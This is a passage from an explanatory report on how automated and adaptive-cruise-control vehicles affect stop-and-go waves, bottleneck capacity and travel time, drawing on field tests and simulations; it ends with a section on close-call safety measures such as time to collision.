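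The controlled car stays as close as it can to the average speed of the traffic. It lets a gap open when the car ahead surges forward, and uses up that gap instead of braking when the car ahead brakes. It covers the same distance in the same time with much less acceleration and braking, which gives the cars behind it a steadier speed to follow.

The researchers tested three versions. In run A, software controlled the speed and an outside observer supplied the target. In run B, a trained driver controlled the speed instead, by watching the speedometer. In run C, the software calculated the target by averaging the car's speed over 38 seconds, roughly one lap. The table compares traffic when the wave first appeared with traffic during the best interval under control.

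| Measure, all cars | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per vehicle-km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Flow (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The damping is convincing because it appeared in all three runs, and the waves came back in runs A and B when the driver returned to normal driving. It depended on the target speed, however. In run A, the best result came at 7.5 m/s, almost exactly the speed of the traffic. At 8.0 m/s, the car repeatedly caught up with the one ahead and had to brake, and a wave formed again.

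The evidence for higher flow is weaker. Flow fell slightly in run C, the only run in which the car determined its own target speed. In run A, the highest flow of all, 2,133 vehicles per hour, came after the driver had taken back control, when a wave was already returning. Flow may have risen because the drivers had got used to the track.

Stern and colleagues conclude that controlling fewer than 5% of vehicles could be enough to manage traffic waves. By the gain formula, if 20 human drivers each have a gain of 1.02, a single controlled car among them needs a gain of about 0.67 to keep disturbances from growing, so it has to remove about a third of every disturbance that reaches it. On the ring, a disturbance also passes through the same number of human drivers each time before it returns to the controlled car. On a road where 5% of vehicles damp waves and the order of vehicles is random,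 about 13% of the damping vehicles would have at least 40 human drivers between them and the next damping vehicle behind.

Keane and Gao simulated a similar ring, using the IDM for the human drivers. A wave cut the average speed to 11.38 m/s. One car running the controller from run A, with computer-tuned settings, raised it to 14.52 m/s, close to the 15 m/s of perfectly even traffic. The IDM did nearly as well (14.47 m/s) when they tuned its settings to damp waves. The same equations can therefore produce waves or remove them, depending on their settings.

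### Six automated cars in a line

*Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of higher automated shares on a straight track about 1.5 kilometres long. Six automated cars followed a lead car that held a constant 20 or 30 km/h. They drove either alone or mixed with 3, 6 or 13 human-driven cars, so the automated share of the following cars was 100%, 67%, 50% or 32%. Much like ordinary ACC, the automated cars used only their own sensors and kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds, while people steered them. For comparison, the researchers repeated the mixed runs with people driving all the cars.

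| Automated share | Lead speed (km/h) | Variation in average speed (km/h), all human → mixed | Length of the line (m), all human → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 20 | 1.62 → 0.42 | 102 → 133 |
| 67% | 30 | 1.80 → 0.56 | 129 → 164 |
| 50% | 20 | 1.09 → 1.04 | 136 → 171 |
| 50% | 30 | 1.49 → 1.12 | 162 → 209 |
| 32% | 20 | 1.12 → 1.10 | 227 → 261 |
| 32% | 30 | 2.31 → 1.12 | 276 → 330 |

At a 67% share, the automated cars clearly suppressed the growth of disturbances. Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect at 50% or 32% on how speed variation grew from car to car. The last row, which looks like an exception, rests on only two all-human runs.

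This is not the threshold p* from the gain formula, because speed variation still grew very slightly along the line even with every follower automated. The automated cars amplified disturbances less than people do, but did not damp them. The linear calculation also does not account for how the benefit nearly vanished on the track once there were six human drivers. In that calculation, replacing a given six drivers divides the disturbance at the tail by the same factor however many other people are in the line. On the track, the lead car held a steady speed, so every disturbance began among the followers, and the people between the automated cars presumably kept adding new ones.

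At an automated share of 67% and a speed of 20 km/h, the calmer traffic formed a line 30% longer than with human drivers alone, so about 23% fewer vehicles could pass in an hour. Different controller settings may avoid this loss. Zheng and colleagues varied the settings in simulations of the 20-vehicle line, fitted to the experiment. Lengthening the time gap from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds calmed the traffic but stretched the line from 251 to 282 metres. Making the automated cars react more strongly to differences in speed also calmed the traffic, and it shortened the line slightly, from 252 to 247 metres. Weakening that reaction by a third led to a collision in the simulation.

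### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest test on a public road took place near Nashville in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the CIRCLES project, a group of universities and carmakers, put 100 modified Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota cars into traffic on Interstate 24. A central server estimated traffic conditions ahead and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Onboard software then overrode the factory ACC to follow that target as far as the vehicle ahead allowed, while the driver steered. Unlike CACC, the system aimed to steady speeds rather than shorten gaps.

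*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement. It follows one of the hundred cars, a Toyota RAV4, in the third of four lanes during the morning rush hour of 16 November. Over about 6.8 kilometres, 276 roadside cameras recorded the path of every vehicle around it. The car's software calculated three accelerations and always used the lowest. The first kept the car safe if the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, the second brought it towards the target speed, and the third anticipated what the vehicle ahead would do next.

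As one wave passed, the variance in speed was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the controlled car and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind it, a reduction of 52%. In the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, the same wave continued through the whole stretch.

The calm did not last. With the same vehicles ahead as the baseline, the result depends on how far back the comparison extends:

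| Vehicles behind the car, up to | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

A 52% cut in variance is a 31% cut in the size of the speed swings, so the car behaved roughly like a vehicle with a gain of 0.7. About 19 human drivers, each with a gain of 1.02, would bring the swings back to their original size, and in slow traffic 19 cars fill a few hundred metres of lane. Hayat and colleagues saw oscillations reappear about 600 metres behind the car, which fits reasonably well for such a crude estimate. However, the measurement covers one car and one wave, and the vehicles ahead and behind met different parts of that wave.

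There is less evidence for the whole fleet. Hayat and colleagues expected the test cars to make up 1% to 3% of traffic. Vanderbilt University's project web page, *CIRCLES*, puts the share at about 5% and reports that the cars smoothed waves and reduced fuel use for all vehicles, but gives no figure for either effect. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) gives the project's goal as improving energy efficiency by at least 10%.

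### Commercial adaptive cruise control

The ACC that people can buy has mostly done the opposite. Lee and colleagues note that carmakers design it for safety and comfort, with little regard for traffic as a whole. Zheng and colleagues review the field tests, and tests of several cars in a row agree closely:

- Milanés and Shladover (2014) drove four ACC cars in a row and found that each one amplified the speed changes of the car ahead, because it responded late.
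- Knoop and colleagues (2019) took seven cars with ACC and automatic steering onto a public freeway. They advised against strings of more than three or four.
- He and colleagues (2020) put three ACC cars between two human drivers on a freeway. The ACC cars amplified disturbances and used 2.7% to 20.5% more energy than cars in all-human traffic.
- Gunter and colleagues (2021) had seven ACC cars follow a leader that slowed down, and the dip grew along the line.
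- Ciuffo and colleagues (2021) tested ten ACC cars behind a leader. They also found amplification, but traced it to the manufacturers' software and the gap setting, so it isn't inherent in ACC.

Speed disturbances grow in strings of cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC) partly because the cars respond slowly. One team measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in a string of five ACC cars, although some of the same researchers had earlier measured 0.8 to 1.2 seconds in a single ACC car, about the same as a human driver. Longer gap settings make ACC steadier but reduce road capacity.

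These findings are consistent with the tests on the ring and on Interstate 24. ACC hardware can damp waves, as the modified RAV4 did with its factory sensors, but only if the software is designed to do so. A rising share of ordinary ACC is therefore no reason to expect smoother traffic.

Radio can help by reducing the delay. Keane and Gao cite road experiments by Ge and colleagues (2018), in which an automated car received data from several vehicles ahead. The car passed on smaller disturbances than it received, and the human drivers behind it also amplified them less.

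### Amplification in lines of a hundred

We can learn little from strings of five or ten cars about mixed traffic at different shares of automated vehicles. Lyu and colleagues calculated gains from the driver settings they had fitted to recorded vehicles, none of which cooperated by radio. They then multiplied the gains along simulated single-lane lines of 100 vehicles. For each combination of speed, share and clustering, they generated 100 random lines, and for each line they used the disturbance frequency that grew most.

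Individual gains were close to 1. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), nine out of ten vehicles had a peak gain below about 1.07. In the worst combinations at that speed, however, the 95th-percentile amplification from the front of the line to the back reached about 3.5, which takes an average gain of only 1.013 per follower. The 95th-percentile amplification peaked at about 1.4 at 20 m/s and stayed below about 1.05 at 30 m/s.

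Amplification was generally worst where automated vehicles were numerous and clustered, especially at the two lower speeds. Vehicles in the same kind of pairing tend to amplify the same slow speed oscillations, so a long string of automated vehicles amplifies one disturbance repeatedly. Alternating automated and human-driven vehicles partly interrupts this buildup. If the gains were below 1, the same string would shrink the disturbance.

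Only slow disturbances grew. At 10 m/s, successive dips in speed were about a minute or more apart, and at higher speeds they were many minutes apart. A short test with a few cars could easily miss these disturbances, and Lyu and colleagues recommend including them in stability tests. Their own estimates for such slow changes are less reliable, because they fitted the driver settings to four-second recordings and used them to predict responses to changes lasting a minute or longer. The IDM also leaves out reaction delay, which is a cause of amplification in commercial ACC according to the road tests. The pattern across speeds is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because disturbances also grew mainly in slow traffic in earlier road observations.

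### Higher capacity, sharper breakdown

In the same study's ring-road simulations, mixtures with many clustered automated vehicles had higher peak flow at medium and high speeds because these vehicles kept shorter headways in steady traffic. These mixtures also lost flow more abruptly once the road became too dense, when flow depends on how vehicles respond to slowing traffic.

When a vehicle brakes in a lane carrying more traffic than human drivers alone could manage, the disturbance grows as it passes through long strings of automated vehicles. Speeds fall into the range where amplification is strongest and where automated vehicles keep longer headways than people, so the lane can no longer carry the arriving flow. More vehicles queue behind, and speeds fall further. In the simulations, bands of slow traffic formed and kept moving backwards around the ring. These bands were more continuous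 in a case with 80% automated vehicles and strong clustering than in one with 20% and some alternation between automated and human-driven vehicles.

Lengthening every gap would lose the extra capacity and might not stop the amplification. Lyu and colleagues consider it more promising to change how automated vehicles respond to the speed of the car ahead. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the same adjustment reduced speed disturbances without lengthening the line of vehicles.

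### When other drivers can take the gap

Drivers could not change lanes on the ring or the test track. A damping vehicle needs a gap that can shrink when the car ahead slows, but on a highway other drivers may move into it. Stern and colleagues anticipated this and designed the controller in run C to catch up gently whenever the gap grew. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022), a study of wave damping by connected vehicles, develops its controllers for a single lane and leaves lane changes and overtaking to future research. It suggests that drivers would have less reason to overtake a vehicle whose controller also responds to the traffic behind it.

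If the leader's speed swings by A above and below the average, with a time P from one dip to the next, the gap ahead of a damping vehicle at constant speed changes by A·P/π. For swings of 3 m/s every 60 seconds, that is 57 metres. In traffic at 65 vehicles per kilometre, where each vehicle takes up about 15 metres, three more cars could fit into the gap at its widest. Each car that moves in forces the damping vehicle to slow down and rebuild the gap, which sends a new disturbance backwards.

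A vehicle that removes only part of the swing needs less room, and how much it must remove depends on the share of damping vehicles. If human drivers have a gain of 1.02 and damping vehicles are evenly spaced, a share of one in 50 requires each damping vehicle to cut the swing by 62%, which takes a change in gap of at least 36 metres. At one in 20, the change must be at least 18 metres. At a share of 28%, each has to remove only 5%, and 3 metres may be enough. Damping is therefore most vulnerable to cut-ins at low shares, where it looked most attractive in the ring experiment.

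The Interstate 24 result shows that some damping still occurs on four busy lanes, at least within a few hundred metres of the car. Cut-ins interfered with it because a vehicle moving in close ahead could switch the controller off, and the driver then had to open a new gap manually before switching it back on. Hayat and colleagues compared speeds in the car's own lane with those in the leftmost lane, rather than the adjacent lane, in case the car had affected the adjacent lane too. They did not count the drivers who moved into the gap or measure the flow across all four lanes, so part of the damping could have come from worsening traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

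## Average speed and travel time at bottlenecks

Travel time on a busy highway depends mostly on whether a queue forms at a bottleneck. The share of automated vehicles affects travel time mainly by changing how likely that queue is to form and how long it gets. A car that damps stop-and-go waves makes the traffic behind it steadier but doesn't necessarily shorten trips.

### Light traffic and heavy traffic

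In light traffic, a car's speed depends on the speed limit, the target speed of its driver or automated system, and how easily it can pass slower vehicles. The distance it keeps from the vehicle ahead hardly matters, because few vehicles are following another closely.

In the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a longer time gap lowers speed only slightly until traffic exceeds the lane's capacity. Suppose a lane of identical cars has the normal driver's settings, and only the time gap changes, from 1.5 seconds to the 2.0 seconds of a cautious ACC user. At 1,000 vehicles per hour, the steady speed falls from about 113 to 107 km/h. At 1,600 vehicles per hour, cars with the shorter gap still travel at about 96 km/h. With the longer gap, the lane can carry only roughly 1,450 vehicles per hour, so a queue forms and speeds drop sharply.

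*Evaluating the Impact of AV Penetration and Behavior on Freeway Traffic Efficiency* (2025) likewise reports that the share of automated vehicles had little effect on speed, in this case on a simulated three-lane freeway with no ramps. At up to 1,000 vehicles per lane per hour, traffic moved at 105 km/h or more whatever the share. At the heaviest demand, 2,600 vehicles per lane per hour, replacing all human-driven vehicles with automated ones raised the average speed from 93.6 to 95.7 km/h. That demand is higher than the peak flows of 2,080 to 2,300 measured on the real roads described earlier, but speeds above 90 km/h suggest that the simulated road had not reached its capacity. The result is therefore good evidence about uncongested traffic but offers little evidence about roads close to jamming.

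The share of automated vehicles can still affect speed below capacity if they are better at overtaking. *Optimization-Based Path-Planning for Connected and non-Connected Automated Vehicles* (Typaldos, Papageorgiou and Papamichail, 2021) simulates automated vehicles that plan eight seconds ahead, balancing desired speed against comfort and collision risk. Human-driven and automated vehicles drew their time gaps from the same range, 0.8 to 1.8 seconds, so any gain had to come from better planning. On a three-kilometre, three-lane motorway, average speed rose with the share of automated vehicles at both 3,000 and 5,000 vehicles per hour. Human drivers also benefited because they met fewer slow vehicles.

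Radio contact between the automated vehicles made little difference at the lower flow, where vehicles had plenty of room to change lanes. It helped more at the higher flow, especially when the automated share was 75% or above, because each automated vehicle then received the plans of most vehicles around it. Typaldos and colleagues did not test bottlenecks, as the simulated motorway had no ramps or lane drops.

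### How a small loss of capacity becomes a long queue

The length of a queue follows from simple bookkeeping:

queue (vehicles) = (arriving flow − flow out of the bottleneck) × time

delay for the last vehicle = queue / flow out of the bottleneck

Suppose a three-lane bottleneck can carry 6,000 vehicles per hour, and 5,950 arrive each hour for two hours. No queue forms. If cautious automated vehicles lower the capacity by 2%, to 5,880, then 70 more vehicles arrive each hour than can get through. After two hours, 140 vehicles are queued, and the last one waits less than a minute and a half.

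The capacity drop makes this much worse. If the flow out of the queue is 10% below the reduced capacity, only 5,292 vehicles per hour get through. The queue then grows by 658 vehicles an hour and reaches 1,316 after two hours, when a driver joining it is delayed by about 15 minutes. On a 10-kilometre trip that normally takes six minutes, this driver's average speed falls from 100 to 29 km/h. If demand then drops to 4,500 vehicles per hour, the queue takes another hour and 40 minutes to clear, and by then drivers have lost about 2,400 hours in total.

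If the arriving flow had been 5,500 vehicles per hour, the same 2% loss of capacity would have delayed no one. The same automated vehicles can therefore have a large effect or no effect in a simulation, depending on the demand its designers chose.

Real bottlenecks don't have a sharp capacity limit. Kerner (2020), in *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, stresses that traffic may break down at a given flow on one day and not on another. In his account, small disturbances near the bottleneck die away, and traffic breaks down when one exceeds a critical size. Automated vehicles can then cause a jam without lowering the peak of the flow curve, by creating larger disturbances where other vehicles merge.

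Kerner finds that ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) can cause traffic to break down at a ramp even when it is string stable, meaning that it damps disturbances along a line of cars. A system that keeps a fixed time gap has to correct its speed whenever a merging car shortens the gap. Kerner proposes a controller that accepts a range of gaps, and in his simulations it produced smaller disturbances and fewer breakdowns. He is comparing his own controller with a rival, and his wider theory of traffic rejects most standard models, including those behind many of the simulations described here. His point about merging doesn't depend on accepting the whole theory.

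### Cautious and jam-avoiding cruise control

In *Will automated vehicles negatively impact traffic flow?*, Calvert, Schakel and van Lint (2017) simulated low-level automation, which includes ACC. They calibrated and validated the simulation against observed traffic and examined the share of automated vehicles, the truck share and the severity of the bottleneck.

At lower shares, automated vehicles slightly reduced flow and capacity, and traffic flow improved only at shares above 70%. Even a small loss of capacity can start a queue on a nearly full road. The capacity drop also appeared slightly larger with automated vehicles present, so queues would discharge a little more slowly.

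In 2006, Kesting, Treiber and colleagues reported a far more hopeful result in *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*. They simulated one lane with an on-ramp, using the IDM for every vehicle. The flow on the main road rose from 1,200 to 1,600 vehicles per hour over two hours and then fell, while the ramp added a constant 280. The combined peak of 1,880 was more than the road could carry with human drivers alone.

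The ACC vehicles differed from human drivers in three settings:

| Setting | Human driver | Jam-avoiding ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap (s) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Without ACC, travel time peaked at nearly three times its normal value. When 10% of vehicles had ACC, the longest individual delay fell by about 30% and the total delay halved, and at 30% the jam disappeared.

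By the paper's approximate formula, shortening the gap by a third when 10% of vehicles are automated improves performance by only about 3%. As in the queue calculation, a small change has a large effect on delay. Here it reduces delay, because traffic breaks down later and the queue stays shorter and clears sooner.

The two studies probably disagree because their vehicles drive differently. Calvert and colleagues studied low-level automation that was already available, whereas Kesting and colleagues explored what a driving style designed to prevent jams could achieve. The most important part of that design was the shorter gap, which has much more influence in the 2006 formula than acceleration or braking, though quicker acceleration also delays breakdown. Both results can be right for the cars they describe, but the 2017 study is the better guide to cars that people could buy.

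The assumptions about human drivers also exaggerated the benefit of the jam-avoiding ACC. Kesting and colleagues mention that the most common time headway in dense traffic on German and Dutch freeways is about 0.9 seconds, but their simulated drivers kept a gap of 1.5 seconds. An ACC car with a one-second gap would add much less capacity if human drivers already followed closely.

Their simulations also suggest why a low share of automated vehicles may do little to clear a queue once it has formed. The flow a road could carry before breakdown rose roughly in proportion to the ACC share. The flow out of a jam rose slowly at first and faster above about 50%, because ACC cars that could pull away briskly were stuck behind slower human drivers. These cars cannot pass on a single lane. The obstruction might be weaker with several lanes, but the study did not include lane changes.

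### Ramp meters and the longest gap setting

A ramp meter is a traffic light on an on-ramp that releases cars a few at a time so that merging vehicles don't overload the highway. Its timing relies on assumptions about how densely human drivers can travel before traffic breaks down. In *Understanding Risks and Opportunities for Ramp Metering Control in a Mixed-Autonomy Future*, Stern and Zare (2025) tested what happens when those assumptions fail. They simulated an hour of peak traffic at five real on-ramps around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, using Minnesota's metering rules and the open-source microsimulation program SUMO.

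The human drivers kept a time gap of 1.26 seconds, the ACC vehicles 2.2 seconds, the fully automated vehicles 1.0 second and the CACC vehicles 0.6 seconds. The table gives average changes on the main road compared with all-human traffic.

| Traffic mix | Vehicles getting through | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% human, 30% ACC | −24% | +36% |
| 30% human, 60% ACC, 10% fully automated | −38% | +36% |
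| 20% human, 20% ACC, 60% fully automated | +9% | 0% |
| 100% ACC | −58% | +61% |
| 100% fully automated | +10% | −41% |
| 100% CACC | +11% | −41% |

A 30% share of ACC vehicles slows traffic far more in Stern and Zare's model than low-level automation did in the simulations by Calvert and colleagues. This is partly because Stern and Zare modelled every ACC vehicle on one car at its longest gap setting. Those vehicles were also slow to leave a queue because their maximum acceleration was only 0.6 m/s², compared with 1.06 m/s² for the human drivers. Drivers who choose shorter gap settings, or who switch ACC off in dense traffic, would slow traffic less.

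The meters made matters worse. The researchers estimate that a lane of human drivers reaches its highest flow at about 32 vehicles per kilometre, and a lane of these ACC vehicles at about 14. The standard rules start metering only at 21 vehicles per kilometre or more. At 18 ACC vehicles per kilometre, the meter therefore keeps letting cars in, although the traffic is already past its peak flow.

Adjusting the meters' thresholds to the traffic mix recovered some of the loss. In all-ACC traffic, the number of vehicles getting through rose by 9% and travel times fell by 11%. With a 30% ACC share, the number getting through rose by 4% and travel times fell by 5%. These gains are worth having because changing a meter's settings costs little, but they are small compared with the original losses.

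Several of the figures need caution. The all-ACC roads carried between 348 and 613 vehicles per lane per hour, less than half the capacity of 1,373 that the researchers calculate for such traffic. Long gaps alone can't explain a flow that low. The 9% gain for the mix with 60% fully automated vehicles also looks unreliable. The results tables list identical figures for that mix at two sites, Plymouth and Oakdale, and using the other value given for Oakdale would reduce the average gain to about 1%. The settings for the fully automated and CACC vehicles are assumptions, and the researchers call the CACC results speculative. The mechanism behind the metering problem is more certain than any of the percentages.

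### Handing back control at the same place

Level 3 systems can create a bottleneck even where there is no ramp or lane drop. Before handing control back to the driver, the system widens the gap to the car ahead to make the handover safer. One car doing this causes little delay, but if many do it at the same spot, each has to slow down with the car ahead and then slow further to open its own gap, so the slowdown grows from car to car.

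Alms and Wagner (2025), in *Traffic capacity constraints from level 3 control transitions*, first simulated handovers of control to the driver in a single line of identical Level 3 cars. Some cars began braking before their own handover request. Cars from about the twentieth onwards had to brake harder than intended. In a line of 32 cars, the last one nearly stopped, although the road ahead of the line was clear.

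The researchers then simulated a two-lane stretch of the A115 motorway near Berlin. Vans and trucks made up a constant 15% of the traffic, and Level 3 cars replaced human-driven cars until they made up the other 85%. For each mix, they raised the demand until they found the highest flow the road could carry, and repeated the search with 12 random patterns of vehicle arrivals.

Without handovers, the highest flow changed little up to an automated share of 40% and rose again beyond 50%. The automated cars kept slightly longer gaps than the human drivers, which lowered capacity, but they also drove more uniformly, and at high shares this outweighed the longer gaps. A similar effect may explain the improvement that Calvert and colleagues found at high shares, because calculating capacity from headways alone gives no such reversal when automated vehicles keep the same gap behind every vehicle.

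When every Level 3 car handed control back to its driver at the end of the permitted zone, the road's maximum flow fell steadily as the share of these cars rose. The drop became marked at shares between 10% and 20%, and at 85% the road had lost nearly 60% of its capacity. A control centre prevented part of this loss by spreading the handover requests along the whole zone, so that neighbouring cars did not hand over at the same time.

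The worst results came when the Level 3 cars were modeled on a system that Mercedes-Benz offers in Germany, which drives at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane and does not overtake. All the Level 3 cars shared that lane with the trucks, and most of the left lane's capacity went unused.

The size of the loss depends on how long people take to respond. Measurements on real roads suggest response times of about 5 seconds, shorter than the simulation assumed, and a few trial runs with quicker drivers raised capacity by around 10%. The car-following model introduces an opposite error because it damps disturbances better than real ACC does. Alms and Wagner acknowledge that SUMO also failed to reproduce how congestion spreads across both lanes. The 60% loss is a worst case in which nearly all vehicles are of one kind and leave automated mode at the same fixed point. The finding for shares of 10%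 to 20% matters more for planning, although the researchers expect even those shares to be many years away.

### Cautious vehicles at ramps

The share of automated vehicles had almost no effect on speed on the freeway without ramps. It had a large effect when the same researchers added an on-ramp or a weaving section, where entering and leaving vehicles cross paths within a short distance. They divided the automated vehicles equally among cautious, normal and aggressive types, with time gaps of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 seconds. The cautious type did not cooperate with other vehicles' lane changes.

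When ramp traffic was 5% of the main flow, average speed rose with the share of automated vehicles. When ramp traffic was 15% or more of the main flow, speed at the on-ramp fell as the share of automated vehicles rose, most clearly when the main road carried 1,750 to 2,200 vehicles per lane per hour. In the weaving section, with heavy demand and a ramp flow of 30%, speeds were below 20 km/h even when every vehicle was automated.

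The three types keep an average gap of 1.0 second, which is short enough for fast traffic with capacity to spare if lane changes don't hold it up. But a cautious vehicle waits for a large space before it changes lanes, and everyone behind it waits too. When the researchers made all the automated vehicles aggressive, the weaving section kept moving at high speed at every ramp flow they tried. The effect on collision risk is harder to judge.

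Reserving the innermost lane of a merging section for automated vehicles kept speeds higher than they were without a reserved lane. The reserved lane worked best when automated vehicles made up at least 60% of traffic and ramp flow was no higher than 15%. Fully automated traffic with a reserved lane exceeded 90 km/h at a 5% ramp flow and 2,200 vehicles per lane per hour. The advantage shrank at heavier ramp flows because every entering vehicle still had to merge.

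*Evaluating the Impact of AV Penetration and Behavior on Freeway Traffic Efficiency* concludes that flow improves consistently only when at least 80% of vehicles are automated. Its results for weaving sections with high ramp flows are an exception, since speeds there stayed very low even at 100%. The simulation also used different car-following models for human-driven and automated vehicles, so some of the change as the automated share rises may reflect the change of model. The comparison between cautious and aggressive automated vehicles is more convincing because it avoids this problem.

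In *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Ahnan and Yun (2026) simulated about 1.5 kilometres of the Harbour Toll Road in Jakarta, which has three lanes in each direction and closely spaced ramps. They gave all the automated vehicles a cautious driving style and raised their share of traffic in steps of 10 percentage points.

| Share of cautious automated vehicles | Average speed (km/h) | Average delay (s) | Vehicles counted |
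|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47 | 54 | 1,294 |
| 10% | 28 | 91 | 1,074 |
| 40% | 32 | 55 | 1,423 |
| 90% | 40 | 16 | 3,118 |
| 100% | 63 | 20 | 4,318 |

A 10% share of automated vehicles made every measure worse. At a 40% share, more vehicles got through than at the start, and delay was back to about its starting value. Average speed did not recover until the share was between 90% and 100%. Automation therefore starts to help on this road at a share of about 40% or above 90%, depending on the measure.

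Ahnan and Yun's starting values are doubtful. They list a time gap of 5 seconds for human drivers, which would limit a lane to fewer than 720 vehicles per hour, about a third of what real lanes carry. Drivers who left such gaps would cause congestion on almost any road, and nearly any automated vehicle would improve on them, so the study probably exaggerates the benefit of full automation. Gaps this long also make the fall in speed at 10% hard to explain by following distances, and the researchers attribute the fall to cautious vehicles mixing badly with unpredictable human drivers. The study is weak evidence for a particular threshold, but its results are consistent with the freeway-segment simulations in showing that cautious vehicles can slow traffic around ramps when people still do most of the driving.

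### Why the best share can lie below 100%

Most of these studies find the best results at full automation, but in a 2021 simulation of a 600-metre, two-lane weaving section, maximum flow peaked when 65% of vehicles were automated. It fell from 2,061 vehicles per lane per hour with human drivers alone to 1,981 at a 10% share, then rose to 3,720 at 65%.

The platoon rules can produce such a peak. Human drivers in the simulation kept an average headway of 1.4 seconds. Automated vehicles kept 1.25 seconds behind a human driver and 1.0 second behind another automated vehicle, but a platoon could contain at most three vehicles. The next automated vehicle had to stay 4 seconds back to leave room for lane changes. In fully automated traffic, the headways for every three vehicles therefore add up to 1.0 + 1.0 + 4.0 = 6 seconds. The average is 2.0 seconds, which is longer than the human headway.

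At low shares, few platoons ever reach three vehicles, so the 4-second gaps are rare and the short headways raise capacity. As the share grows, full platoons follow one another more often and the long gaps multiply. For vehicles in random order, the headways alone give these capacities for one lane:

| Share of automated vehicles | Mean headway (s) | Capacity (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 | 2,570 |
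| 20% | 1.36 | 2,640 |
| 35% | 1.35 | 2,670 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 2,630 |
| 65% | 1.46 | 2,470 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 2,220 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1,800 |

The calculated peak is near 35% and very flat. In the simulation, the peak was at 65% and much higher, so lane changes and how platoons formed must have mattered as well. The researchers suggest that, at high shares, platoons left human drivers few openings, and those who had to cross the traffic slowed down while they searched for one. They also capped the flow entering the section at 2,800 vehicles per lane per hour, which may have hidden further gains at high shares.

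The road can't sustain a flow of 3,720 vehicles per lane per hour. That flow corresponds to a headway of 0.97 seconds, shorter than any headway the vehicles were supposed to keep, and it occurred when only 2,200 vehicles per lane per hour were entering. The researchers recorded the best five-minute interval of each run, so the number may reflect a short burst of vehicles leaving together. It is plausible that the best share of automated vehicles is below 100%, but the exact share is not well established.

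Designers could change which share of automated vehicles carries the most traffic by changing the rules those vehicles follow. Longer platoons would raise capacity where few vehicles change lanes. In a weaving section, automated vehicles would avoid most of the 4-second gaps if they followed closely by default and made room only when another vehicle needed it. Full automation might then carry the most traffic.

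In the same simulation, average speed and flow responded differently to the share of automated vehicles. With very heavy inflow, a 20% share lowered the average speed by up to 11.5 km/h from its all-human value of about 83 km/h. The largest increase, 7.2 km/h, came at a 95% share, where traffic moved at nearly the 90 km/h limit, although maximum flow had peaked at a much lower share.

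## Measuring collision risk and counting conflicts

Simulations produce speeds and flows directly, but not a realistic number of crashes, so safety studies count close calls instead.

### Why simulated drivers hardly ever crash

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle a distance s away. To stop in time, it must brake at v²/(2s). With the smaller terms left out, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives

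braking = (v²/(2s))² / b

where b is comfortable braking, 2 m/s² for a normal driver. If the car needs 4 m/s² to stop in time, the simulated driver brakes at 4²/2 = 8 m/s². That is more than necessary, so the danger eases and the braking settles back towards the comfortable value. The basic model puts no ceiling on braking, and its drivers react at once and never look away from the road.

Modellers could add lapses of attention, but crashes at a realistic rate would still be too rare to count. In 2022, about 3.3 vehicles were in a police-reported crash for every million miles driven in the United States, according to figures that Waymo cites. At that rate, a simulation of 4,000 vehicles each driving 20 kilometres in an hour would average about 0.16 crashed vehicles per hour. Comparing two shares of automated vehicles would take thousands of simulated hours.

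### Measuring a close call

*Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), TechBrief* (Gettman and Shelby, 2008) defines a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless someone takes evasive action. For example, a driver might cut across two lanes and force another to brake. Engineers have studied conflicts since the late 1960s.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 8 m/s has a TTC of 20 / 8 = 2.5 seconds. The calculation assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, so it can't detect some dangers. For example, a car five metres behind another at 108 km/h has no TTC if their speeds match. Modified time to collision also accounts for acceleration. If two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at the same speed and the leader brakes at 4 m/s² while the follower holds its speed,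 the gap closes in 3.2 seconds.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one vehicle leaving a point on the road and another arriving there. For example, the PET is 0.8 seconds if a vehicle reaches a point 0.8 seconds after a car changing lanes clears it. Unlike TTC, PET doesn't require an assumption about future speeds.

Neither measure shows how bad a collision would be. Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash, is one of the best predictors of injury. In a simulation, it has to be calculated for a hypothetical crash, and a simple estimate assumes the two vehicles stick together. If a car at 30 m/s hits a car of equal weight at 22 m/s, both end up at 26 m/s, and each has a Delta-V of 4 m/s. If the striking vehicle is instead a truck ten times as heavy, the car's Delta-V is 7.3 m/s and the truck's is 0.7 m/s.

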